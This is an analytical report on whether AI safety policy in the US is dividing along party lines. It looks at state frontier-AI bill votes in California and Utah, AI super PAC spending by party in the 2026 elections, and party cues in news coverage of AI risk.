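In 2025 Democrats in the California Assembly voted unanimously for a frontier AI bill, while Republicans split over it. Republicans held too few seats to change the result. Utah is a better test because Republicans control its legislature. A committee there approved a similar bill without dissent in January 2026, but the White House objected and the full state House never voted on it.

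### California: united Democrats, divided Republicans

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to write, follow and publish a safety framework, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The Assembly passed it 59–7 on 12 September 2025. The California Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) lists members by name but not by party. Twenty members voted together against several Democratic bills that night, and the Assembly had 20 Republicans. If they are the same people, Democrats voted 55–0 for SB 53 and Republicans voted 7–4 against it. The gap between the shares of each party voting yes would then be 63.6 percentage points, close to the 66.5-point gap in the US Senate's vote on the McCain–Lieberman climate bill in 2003.

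Other bills that the Assembly passed the same day put the score in context:

| Subject of the bill | Yes–no | Democrats voting yes | Republicans voting yes | Party difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political reform law (SB 42) | 59–20 | 59 of 59 | 0 of 20 | 100 |
| Transport (SB 63) | 46–20 | 46 of 46 | 0 of 20 | 100 |
| Wildfires (SB 629) | 59–18 | 59 of 59 | 0 of 18 | 100 |
| **Frontier AI (SB 53)** | **59–7** | **55 of 55** | **4 of 11** | **63.6** |
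| Hazardous waste (SB 404) | 65–1 | 52 of 52 | 13 of 14 | 7.1 |
| Energy (SB 80) | 80–0 | 60 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 0 |

Nine Republicans did not vote on SB 53. All nine had voted on a gambling bill immediately before it, so they were probably present and chose not to vote. A California bill needs a majority of all 80 members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Among all members, 91.7% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans supported the bill, a difference of 71.7 points. But the nine could have opposed it openly, as seven other Republicans did, so they may have found either vote awkward.

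Republicans had been more supportive in the spring. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the state Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May, so at least seven of its ten Republicans voted yes. In September the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 29–8. If all eight opponents were Republicans, at most two Republicans voted yes, and the score was at least 80.

The bill had changed a great deal in between. The early version protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster, and a committee analysis of it recorded no opposition. Lawmakers added the safety frameworks later. One draft also required yearly outside audits from 2030, but they dropped that requirement before the final votes. Republican support fell as the bill's requirements for developers grew. The US Senate showed the same pattern on climate between 1997 and 2003. National politics may have contributed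 too, because Congress was fighting over its moratorium on state AI laws in the same months.

California's next law on the subject, SB 813, had more Republican support. It deals with independent organizations that verify AI systems, and it took its final form in September 2026. The Assembly passed it 67–6 in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Democrats hold at most 60 of the 80 seats, so at least seven Republicans must have voted yes. Even if all six opponents were Republicans, the score was at most about 46.

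An earlier version of SB 813 met more opposition in the state Senate, which passed it 31–7. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) records that one Republican on the judiciary committee, Suzette Martinez Valladares, voted for it, and two Republicans on the appropriations committee, which looks at cost, voted against it. Trump signed his order against state AI laws between the Assembly's votes on SB 53 and SB 813, and California Republicans did not become more hostile in that time. But the two bills do different things, so this is only mild evidence that the parties were not moving apart.

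### Laws from Democratic states

According to PYMNTS, New York's RAISE Act requires AI developers to disclose their risk assessments and plans for reducing the risks. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it in December 2025. Illinois, which Democrats also control, has its own frontier AI law.

Democrats pass most laws of every kind in states that they control, so a map of these laws can't by itself show that AI safety has become a Democratic cause. LegiScan labels SB 53 a "partisan bill" because both its sponsors were Democrats, but the Senate first passed it with no votes against. The label would fit almost any bill passed by a legislature where one party holds three-quarters of the seats.

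Republican votes in these states also have few consequences. A Republican legislator in California can support a safety bill without being responsible for how it works, or oppose it without stopping it. Party leaders in Washington have little reason to pressure someone whose vote doesn't affect the outcome. Where Republicans hold the majority, they decide whether the bill passes, and a Republican president may care a lot about that decision.

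### Utah's HB 286

Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to a summary by Better Utah, those with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone carry out a weapons attack or major cyberattack. They would have had 15 days to report a safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to notify law enforcement if the danger was imminent. Fines would have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

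The bill also required large developers to have child protection plans if minors were likely to use their chatbots. Fiefia led with this requirement. At the committee hearing on 27 January, he told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family says ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself (Cabrera, 2026). The committee recommended the bill 8–0, with two members not voting.

The full House reached the bill on 5 February. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, moved to "circle" it, which in Utah means leaving a bill on the calendar without a vote. A week later the White House sent the legislature a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo does not name an objectionable provision or give a legal argument. The House sent the bill back to its rules committee on 3 March and filed it with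 the failed bills three days later.

The legislative record shows that HB 286 never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast reported that it died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast may have confused it with HB 438, another of Fiefia's bills, which would have set rules for chatbots. The House passed HB 438 68–1 and the Senate defeated it 12–15 on 5 March, according to PolicyRisk's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026).

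### Did the White House kill the bill?

Melissa McKay, who works on child safety in Utah and campaigned for the bill, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the White House memo had caused enough confusion to doom it. Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026) and other reports also linked the bill's stalling to the White House's opposition. But Snider had the bill put on hold a week before the date on the memo, which complicates that explanation.

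However, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which first reported the letter on 15 February, cited a source who said that White House officials had privately urged Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks to drop the bill. The source said they had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. Those conversations began at about the time the House set the bill aside, so they could have influenced Snider even though the memo could not.

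Utah's Republican leaders gave their own reasons. House Speaker Mike Schultz told Deseret News (2026) that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and that lawmakers needed more time to study the rest. Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore objected that it regulated the technology itself, whereas the state's earlier AI laws had dealt with particular uses. The defeat of HB 438 suggests that some of these doubts were real, although leaders who had just given way to the president would want to sound as if they had doubts all along. HB 438 dealt directly with children and chatbots and had the backing of Utah's legislative leaders, but a Senate with a large Republican majority voted it down.

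The memo probably kept HB 286 from coming back after the House paused it. It is less likely that the bill would have passed easily if the White House had stayed silent.

Republicans who objected to the White House's interference were not necessarily defending the bill's provisions on catastrophic risk. Governor Spencer Cox said in February that regulation should be left to the states. But in remarks quoted in KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), he distinguished developing a model to compete with China from selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", and promised to act on the second. The head of Utah's commerce department made nearly the same distinction, between how companies build AI and how they deploy it.

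This makes the 8–0 committee vote harder to interpret. Some members may have cared mainly about the child protection plans and accepted the frontier model duties that came with them. Utah Republicans may be willing to regulate AI products but much less willing to regulate the development of advanced AI, which is the focus of concerns about losing control.

Utah's legislative leaders were not following public opinion. Deseret News reported two polls of Utah voters. In one, 87% wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses, and in the other, more than 90% supported every component of HB 286. Voters often like individual safety rules when a pollster describes them, and 80% in the first poll said that monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly the parents' job. Still, it is hard to argue that Republican voters forced the bill's defeat.

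On 23 June Fiefia, the bill's author, challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result shows that a Republican can resist the White House on AI in a very conservative state and still win a primary. It was not a referendum on AI, since primaries also depend on other factors, such as local reputations and outside money.

### How many Republicans think like Fiefia?

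In early March, fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon AI bills. They mentioned the risks at leading AI companies as well as harm to children, and argued that state action was consistent with conservative principles. The signers were a little over 1% of the roughly 4,000 Republicans in state legislatures.

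The cross-party letter of 16 June against the proposed federal freeze on state AI laws had 203 signers, but it is weaker evidence of lawmakers' views on the danger of AI. State lawmakers of any party could sign it to protect their own powers without wanting a frontier AI bill. Signing the March letter was politically riskier, because its signers were telling a president of their own party that his officials were wrong.

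The signers of both letters volunteered, like the sponsors of bipartisan bills in Congress, so the letters don't show how many of their colleagues would vote with them. The same is true of the national task force on state AI policy that Fiefia leads with Monique Priestley, a Democrat from Vermont.

Other AI bills in Republican states met similar resistance. In Florida, the state Senate passed an AI Bill of Rights that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. His position aligns more clearly with the president's than anything Schultz said in Utah. In Ohio, the Republican Thad Claggett was rewriting a bill to bar AI from legal personhood and planned to ask the White House for its views once the text was ready. Neither bill is clearly a frontier AI bill. The Ohio bill concerns legal status,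 and a legislator could support it without fearing advanced AI.

Fiefia remained polite about the administration and described the memo as the start of a dialogue, although he later told NPR that the intervention was why his bill never got a vote (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). Republicans who want AI rules have mostly tried to persuade Trump that such rules fit his agenda. That leaves room for compromise, but it also means that their voters hear few Republicans criticize him on AI.

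### Colorado retreats too

Colorado is the clearest case of Democrats weakening an AI law. Governor Jared Polis replaced the state's 2024 act in May 2026. The original act mainly targeted discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It was broader in some ways than a frontier AI bill because it covered many ordinary businesses, but it had little to do with the risk of losing control of advanced systems.

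Colorado was the only state that Trump's December 2025 order named, and his Justice Department sued over the state's AI act before Polis replaced it. Democrats in Colorado and Republicans in Utah each backed away from an AI law after the administration objected to it. The administration used a lawsuit in the Democratic state and persuasion in the Republican one, as one would expect from a Republican president.

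Colorado's rewrite of its AI law is poor evidence that the state's Democrats now worry less about losing control of AI, because the law they weakened concerned a different danger. It does show that a tally of state laws reflects both how well states withstand federal pressure and what their parties believe.

### Local officials before the national parties took sides

A survey of local officials offers a baseline from before Biden and Trump divided over AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, questioned elected officials in counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022 and again a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. They had 524 responses in the first year and 504 in the second. These are the shares who agreed that the government should regulate AI:

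| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | All officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 75% | 43% | +32 | 56% |
| 2023 | 84% | 68% | +16 | 74% |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats halved in a year because Republicans moved much further. Over the same period, the share of officials who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

Democrats and Republicans expected fairly similar risks and benefits from AI but disagreed about what the government should do. They therefore differed over regulation before either president had made AI a party issue. This supports O'Brian's argument that people split over new issues along older divisions, in this case over how much the government should interfere with business. It also shows that the division can narrow quickly when people grow more alarmed.

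These officials were not state legislators, and most of them thought it unlikely they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Supporting regulation in a survey had no consequences for them. The results also do not show what local Republicans think now that their president has come out against binding rules. Repeating the question in a new survey would be useful, because a gap well above 16 points would suggest that officials had followed their national leaders.

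### What the sessions of 2027 can reveal

The most informative event would be a recorded floor vote on a frontier AI bill in a legislature that Republicans control. Fiefia enters the Utah Senate in 2027 and could introduce such a bill. Leaving out the child protection plans would make the vote a cleaner test, because members would have to decide whether catastrophic risk alone justified imposing duties on developers. If most Republicans supported that bill, it would be stronger evidence against party sorting than any vote in California.

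Bills that never reach a vote matter as much as those that do. HB 286 has no score because it never got a floor vote, but its fate reveals more about the Republican Party than SB 53's score of 63.6. Anyone tracking the issue should therefore count how many frontier bills Republicans introduce, how many clear a committee, and how many their leaders bring to the floor. A fall in the first number would be easy to miss, because lawmakers who expect a call from the White House may not write a bill at all.

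More frontier AI laws in Democratic states would be weak evidence of a partisan split, because Democrats will probably pass more laws of every sort after their gains in November 2026. In California, a better sign would be whether the Republicans who supported SB 53 or SB 813 also support the next set of duties on developers.

A federal law could make all these measures harder to interpret. If it barred states from regulating how developers manage risk, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would, Republican state legislators might stop writing frontier bills because the bills had become pointless. If it only set a minimum that states could exceed, known as floor preemption, the bills would still serve a purpose, so a Republican's choice not to write one would reflect a view about the policy.

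If the White House sends another memo and Utah's legislature drops another bill, Republicans may still be yielding to pressure that will end when this administration leaves office. If the legislature drops the bill without any word from the White House, opposition to frontier rules will look much more like the party's own position.

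## Is AI super PAC money moving towards one party?

AI super PAC money is mostly not moving towards one party, although the industry's richest donors favour Republicans in their other giving. Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI spending in the 2026 federal elections. One wants light rules for AI and the other wants strict rules, but each backed both Republicans and Democrats. If the issue had sorted along party lines, the first would have backed Republicans and the second Democrats.

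### Two networks with an arm for each party

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and favors light regulation under a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It funds two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Those gifts make up nearly all of the $75.1 million that Leading the Future itself has raised, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter by the technology writer Molly White.

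The Public First super PAC network wants stricter safeguards and opposes freezing state laws unless adequate federal rules replace them. It has a Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and a Republican arm, Defending Our Values PAC. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs the network with Chris Stewart, a Republican. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it went to elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that millions more came from undisclosed donors.

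The networks are closer on policy than their feud suggests. According to a CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, both support some safeguards and want to protect children online. They mainly disagree about preemption, so their spending, like votes on preemption, is only indirect evidence of how the parties divide on AI risk.

Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* describes how, in 2024, Fairshake funded separate Democratic and Republican committees whose ads never mentioned crypto. The AI networks' ads usually don't mention AI either. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that these ads often told Democrats that a candidate would stand up to Trump, and told Republicans that Trump had endorsed a candidate.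 Voters can't have learned much from the ads about where either party stands on AI.

Two newer groups began spending in 2026. Guardrails Alliance launched in June to oppose industry groups such as Leading the Future. It spent more than $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic representative from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana. Building the Future, a super PAC in the Leading the Future network, supports data centres. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that the group behind the super PAC cited Georgia, Texas and Colorado, which has a Democratic governor, as models for other states. But Building the Future's $2.5 million of spending appears to have gone entirely to one Republican, Darline Graham of South Carolina.

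### Spending by party

Super PACs must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) which candidates they spend money to support or oppose. In February, for example, Think Big filed a *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) with the FEC, listing $124,722 of digital advertising about Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate in New York, along with the dates and the company it paid. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* accuses Think Big and American Mission of routing payments through shell companies. Even if the complaint is right, the party totals would not change, because it concerns who ultimately received the money.

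PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* adds up these filings through 11 November. The last column below leaves out Bores's primary, where the two networks spent $23.2 million for and against him.

| Network and arm | Party of its candidates | All spending | Without the Bores race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future: Think Big | Democrats | $19.7 million | $11.5 million |
| Leading the Future: American Mission | Republicans | $16.3 million | $16.3 million |
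| **Democratic share** | | **55%** | **41%** |
| Public First: Jobs and Democracy | Democrats | $18.9 million | $3.9 million |
| Public First: Defending Our Values | Republicans | $7.9 million | $7.9 million |
| **Democratic share** | | **71%** | **33%** |

Public First looks like the more Democratic network when the Bores race is included, as one would expect if AI money were dividing along party lines. Without that race, two-thirds of Public First's spending went through its Republican arm, a slightly larger share than Leading the Future's.

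These shares change easily because the sums are small. The table omits Building the Future, whose $2.5 million would lower Leading the Future's Democratic share from 41% to 38%. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California Democrat. The table omits that gift too, and adding it raises Public First's Democratic share from 33% to 47%. With both additions, Public First's share is 9 points higher than Leading the Future's, which is the direction expected if AI risk is sorting by party, but the Wiener gift alone moved Public First's share by about 14 points.

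Both networks mostly supported candidates rather than opposing them. Leading the Future spent $27.9 million for candidates and $8.2 million against, nearly all of it against Bores. Public First spent $25.3 million for candidates and $1.4 million against.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In 2026 he ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district, where the Democratic primary in June practically decides who wins the seat. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

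Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who had campaigned on AI safety. No AI company had spent heavily to elect Lasher. In his victory speech, he told the companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). Leading the Future had defeated Bores, who wrote a law it disliked, but as a representative Lasher might well vote the same way Bores would have.

All of this money counts as spending on a Democrat, but none of it shows a preference between the parties, because a Democrat was going to represent the district whoever won. The race does show that donors disagreed about AI safety strongly enough to spend $23 million on one Democratic primary.

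Leading the Future also lost some support as a result. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman withdrew a second $25 million he had planned to give, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. In mid-October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

### Primaries and safe seats hide a preference

Most of the money went to primaries, where candidates of the same party compete. *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026) puts the two networks' spending by late October at $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election. Leading the Future alone spent about $27.4 million on primaries.

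A super PAC network can easily support both parties in primaries, because helping a friendly Republican win the nomination in a Republican district, or a friendly Democrat in a Democratic one, doesn't affect which party controls Congress. In Texas, American Mission helped three candidates win crowded Republican primaries, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that it paid for nearly half of all advertising supporting one of them, Chris Gober. In Illinois the same month, AI and crypto groups spent millions on Democratic primaries and often lost, according to Fortune (2026).

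Close general elections are a much better test of whether the money is moving towards one party, because helping one party's candidate hurts the other party. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

Direct contributions from AI companies and executives to candidates show how much safe seats can hide. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists these contributions in races where the AI super PACs it tracks did not spend, along with ratings from the Cook Political Report, an election-forecasting newsletter. Cook rates a race Solid when one party is almost certain to win, then Likely, Lean and Toss-up as it gets closer. Twenty of the listed candidates, ten from each party, received about $2 million in total.

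| Races counted | To Democrats | To Republicans | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty candidates | $848,494 | $1,170,295 | 58% |
| Leaving out Solid races | $248,750 | $753,174 | 75% |
| Leaving out Solid and Likely races | $36,500 | $639,149 | 95% |

Seven of the ten Democrats, including Hakeem Jeffries and Ro Khanna, were running in races rated Solid. Giving in such a race gains the donor access to an influential member but does little to help that member's party win a majority. Without those gifts, a modest preference for Republicans becomes a strong one.

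The 95% comes from only five candidates, and all four Republicans were incumbents. Donors like incumbents, and in a bad year for Republicans, many of the vulnerable incumbents were Republicans. The two largest Republican recipients, Dan Sullivan of Alaska and John Cornyn of Texas, are senators, who raise more than House members. The example is therefore more useful for showing why safe seats should be excluded than for measuring how Republican the industry is.

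Super PAC spending on close races shows the same pattern. Leading the Future spent more than $500,000 supporting each of two Republicans who lost, Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. On 16 September it announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in states including Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota, as the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported. Its largest commitment of the autumn was to the Republican in South Carolina.

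### Darline Graham's defeat

Graham was a sitting senator in a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission spent $2.3 million on her, and Building the Future added $2.5 million in the final weeks as her lead disappeared. She won 46.5% of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

This is the strongest single piece of evidence that Leading the Future leans Republican, since it put nearly $5 million into a seat that mattered for control of the Senate. But the spending may have begun as a safe investment. The other states on the September list were also strongly Republican, so the network probably expected to gain goodwill from senators who would win anyway. Having publicly supported Graham, it had a reason to keep spending when Graham was at risk of losing.

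Carson argued afterwards that her defeat proved "being pro-data center can't help you", Miller and colleagues reported. But he runs the rival network, and Republicans lost seats across the country that night, so we can infer little about AI from her defeat alone.

### Who won, and what win rates measure

Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 (85%) won, with two races still uncalled when Bloomberg counted. Public First supported 17, and 10 (59%) won. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI.

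Weighting by money reverses the order. Leading the Future spent $6.8 million on general-election races with a called winner, and 69% of it supported the winning side, compared with 77% of Public First's $1.1 million, by PaidForPolitics' count. That count excludes Building the Future, whose $2.5 million for Graham would reduce Leading the Future's figure to about 50%.

Across all groups, 44% of outside money in the general election was on the winning side, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*. The figure was 1% for America PAC, which Elon Musk founded, and 22% for Defend American Jobs, Fairshake's Republican arm. Groups that backed Republicans in close races did badly in 2026. Leading the Future did better mainly because it stayed out of most of those races.

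Public First's election results may affect party sorting on AI risk more than its spending did. It backed candidates in both parties, but several of its Republicans lost. Its winners include Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, both Democrats who wrote well-known state AI laws, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. Although the network spent heavily on Republicans, it probably now has more Democratic than Republican allies in Congress, because voters were choosing between the parties for reasons other than AI.

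A candidate's donors are a poor guide to the candidate's position on AI. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed the kind of state AI rules that the super PAC's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the super PAC's largest beneficiaries, wants federal AI safeguards.

### Why press reports give different totals

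White warns in White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, her tracker of crypto and AI money, that contributions, committee receipts and election spending are the same money at three stages. Suppose the Brockmans give $1 million to Leading the Future, which transfers it to Think Big, which buys $1 million of advertising. Someone who adds the gift, the transfer and the advertising will report $3 million. The published totals also cover different groups and dates:

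| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April they had raised |
| $75.1 million | What Leading the Future itself had raised, by Citation Needed's count |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms, according to Bloomberg |
| $36.0 million | Think Big's and American Mission's spending for and against federal candidates |
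| More than $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own account |
| $26.8 million | Spending for and against federal candidates by Public First's two arms |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker |

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported $140 million, which is probably so high because it includes promised money, such as the gift that Brockman later withdrew, and money for affiliates that do not disclose it. The $54 million is probably everything Leading the Future spent, including staff, consultants and state races. Subtracting it from $75.1 million leaves about $21 million, and the group finished the campaign with just over $20 million. Including Building the Future, its federal candidate spending was about $38 million, which matches separate press estimates of $27.4 million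 for primaries and about $10 million for the general election.

The gap is larger for Public First, where about $36 million of the $63 million it claims to have spent does not appear in its arms' reported spending on candidates. The Wiener gift and other transfers explain about $4 million of that, and the nonprofit's campaigns on AI policy may explain much of the rest. Nobody can assign the $36 million to a party, so the party shares for Public First cover less than half of its claimed spending.

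The $79 million is higher than the two networks' combined $62.8 million because it includes other groups, such as Guardrails Alliance. Earlier figures were lower because the campaign was still under way. White's tracker showed $55.5 million in August, when the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that more than $20 million had also gone to state races, mostly from Meta and Google.

The sources still disagree on some totals, but not by enough to change the comparison between the parties much. Transformer's *Think Big*, which runs to 1 December, puts that committee's spending at $18.8 million, about $900,000 less than PaidForPolitics does. For the Bores race, Sledge counted $21.3 million and Fortune counted $27 million, though Fortune's figure may include other groups that supported him.

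### What the donors did with their own money

The people who fund Leading the Future also give to many other political efforts. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns. Musk spent more than $445 million, about seven times what the two AI networks together put into federal races. About $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas.

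Some of these figures overlap. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network that supports both parties, and $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, for a total of $50 million. They gave nothing on that scale to a Democratic equivalent. Similarly, the $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz probably includes their $50 million for Leading the Future.

The super PAC networks' spending is a better signal of whether AI has sorted along party lines than billionaires' personal donations, because donors set up the networks to influence AI policy. Personal donations also reflect a billionaire's other interests. Musk owns companies that build cars and rockets, and Andreessen and Horowitz have large investments in crypto. Oil companies' donations raised the same problem in the climate dispute.

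But donors' personal gifts are a better guide to which party they want in power, and they make better party cues. A Democratic candidate can tell voters that the president of OpenAI gave $25 million to Trump, and hardly anyone will reply that he gave the same amount to a network with a Democratic arm. If voters come to associate the AI industry with Republicans, these gifts will be part of the reason, whatever the donors intended.

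An openly one-party AI group would combine the two signals. Innovation Council Action, a Republican-focused nonprofit aligned with the White House, pledged $100 million for the midterms. Its donors include the crypto investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, according to The Next Web (2026). The pledge was larger than the two networks' total spending on federal candidates, but PaidForPolitics does not list any spending by the group on either side.

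### Will the money follow power?

Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress while donors were making these gifts, so a business that wanted favourable treatment would have given to them whatever its owners believed. A week before Trump's inauguration, Tools for Humanity, a company that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. According to the Brennan Center, this is the only federal contribution the company has ever disclosed. Altman later gave the legal maximum to Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee with the most power over AI bills, and to Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws. Altman may have given to Guthrie because of his position, but the gift to Tillis looks more like a reward for agreeing with the industry.

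If donors give to whichever party holds power, some of this money should move to Democrats now that they have won Congress. Conway had already started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. But Trump remains president and can veto bills, so giving to Republicans still buys a lot of influence.

Leading the Future's goals also give it reasons to fund both parties. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats will have 56, so if they all support a safety bill, the industry can still block it by keeping 41 of the 44 Republicans opposed. That is a reason to give more to Republicans after losing the election. But to pass a federal law that overrides state rules, the network needs Democratic leaders to schedule a vote and Democratic senators to support it.

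Filings in 2027 will help distinguish between these explanations. Super PACs that report quarterly in an election year will switch to half-yearly reports, so their first useful ones are due on 31 July. Candidates will still report quarterly, starting on 15 April.

Leading the Future funded its two arms, American Mission and Think Big, equally in the first half of 2026, which provides a baseline. It sent each arm $5 million in the first quarter and, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), $10 million in the second. If American Mission starts to receive two or three times as much as Think Big, the network will have begun to favor one party. Another sign would be donors switching from Leading the Future to Innovation Council Action, though a nonprofit can keep such gifts secret.

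AI executives' personal gifts are best compared with gifts from other industries. Banks and drug companies will presumably also give more to Democrats once Democrats run the committees. If AI executives shift towards Democrats by about as much, their preference for Republicans in 2025 and 2026 was mostly because Republicans held power. If other businesses shift and AI executives do not, or if AI executives give only to Democrats who oppose safety rules, AI policy is the more likely explanation.

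## Do news media give their audiences partisan cues about AI risk?

Some news stories about AI report where Trump or the Democrats stand, but nobody appears to publish a regular count of them. In the most detailed comparison, which ends in October 2024, left- and right-leaning outlets emphasized different dangers and used politicized language about some of them, though not about loss of control.

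### What counts as a party cue

To count party cues, researchers look for a party figure whom the audience can identify, a stance that the figure takes, and the direction of that stance. For AI, the direction could be towards tighter restrictions or towards looser ones. These invented sentences illustrate the rule:

| Sentence in a news story | Party figure? | Stance and direction? | Party cue? |
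|---|---|---|---|
| A Republican senator said Congress should leave AI companies alone. | Yes | Yes, looser | Yes |
| A Democratic senator will chair the hearing on AI. | Yes | No | No |
| Leading scientists called for a pause in AI development. | No | Yes, tighter | No |
| Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans, a poll found. | Voters only | No | No |

The last sentence is a borderline case. Readers learn from it what people like them think, which could influence them, but no leader has taken a position.

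The effect of a cue can depend on the reader's party. The Republican senator's remark is an in-party cue for Republican readers, who may adopt the senator's view, and an out-party cue for Democratic readers, who may move away from it.

Many studies of AI news count frames (the ways stories define a problem), which are easy to confuse with party cues. A story about an AI race with China uses a frame that Trump favours, but it contains a party cue only if it reports what he or another politician wants.

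### Climate news and the other party's leaders

Researchers have measured party cues most thoroughly for climate change. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) asked why Republicans had become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of scepticism for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one for 1986 to 2014. They then used automated analysis of news coverage to track possible causes over the same periods, including cues from each party's leaders.

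Changes in climate scepticism, including among Republican voters, were associated with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. Merkley and Stecula conclude that Republicans were reacting against Democrats who urged climate action. They also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans to test whether party cues could cause such a reaction.

An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that often criticizes the environmental movement, similarly argues that Republicans heard about climate change overwhelmingly from politicians they opposed, and that even mainstream conservative outlets had a mixed record on the subject.

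The polling evidence is weaker than the number of polls suggests. It covers only 14 years, or 56 quarters, which also included a deep recession, Obama's election and the rise of the Tea Party. Politicians may also speak up more when opinion is already shifting. The experiment avoids these problems, but it recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays them to do small online tasks, and they are not a cross-section of the country. Most of them probably already knew that Democrats wanted action on climate change. Reminding them would change few minds, so the experiment may understate the cue's effect when it is new information.

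Other research gives more weight to a voter's own party. Meyer (2018), in *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism*, compared states where a Republican had narrowly won the governorship with states where one had narrowly lost, which should be alike in most other ways. A Republican win made Republican residents 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to believe in global warming and had no such effect on Democrats. The exact figure deserves caution because the effect is surprisingly large for one governor, and a new governor changes policies as well as headlines. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a theory in which Republicans respond only to Democrats.

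Both kinds of cue are now available for AI. If Merkley and Stecula are right, Democrats who campaign for strict rules could turn Republican voters against those rules even if Republican leaders said nothing. Trump's enthusiasm for AI could likewise make Democrats more suspicious of it. A count of only what each party's leaders tell their own supporters would miss these cues from the opposing party.

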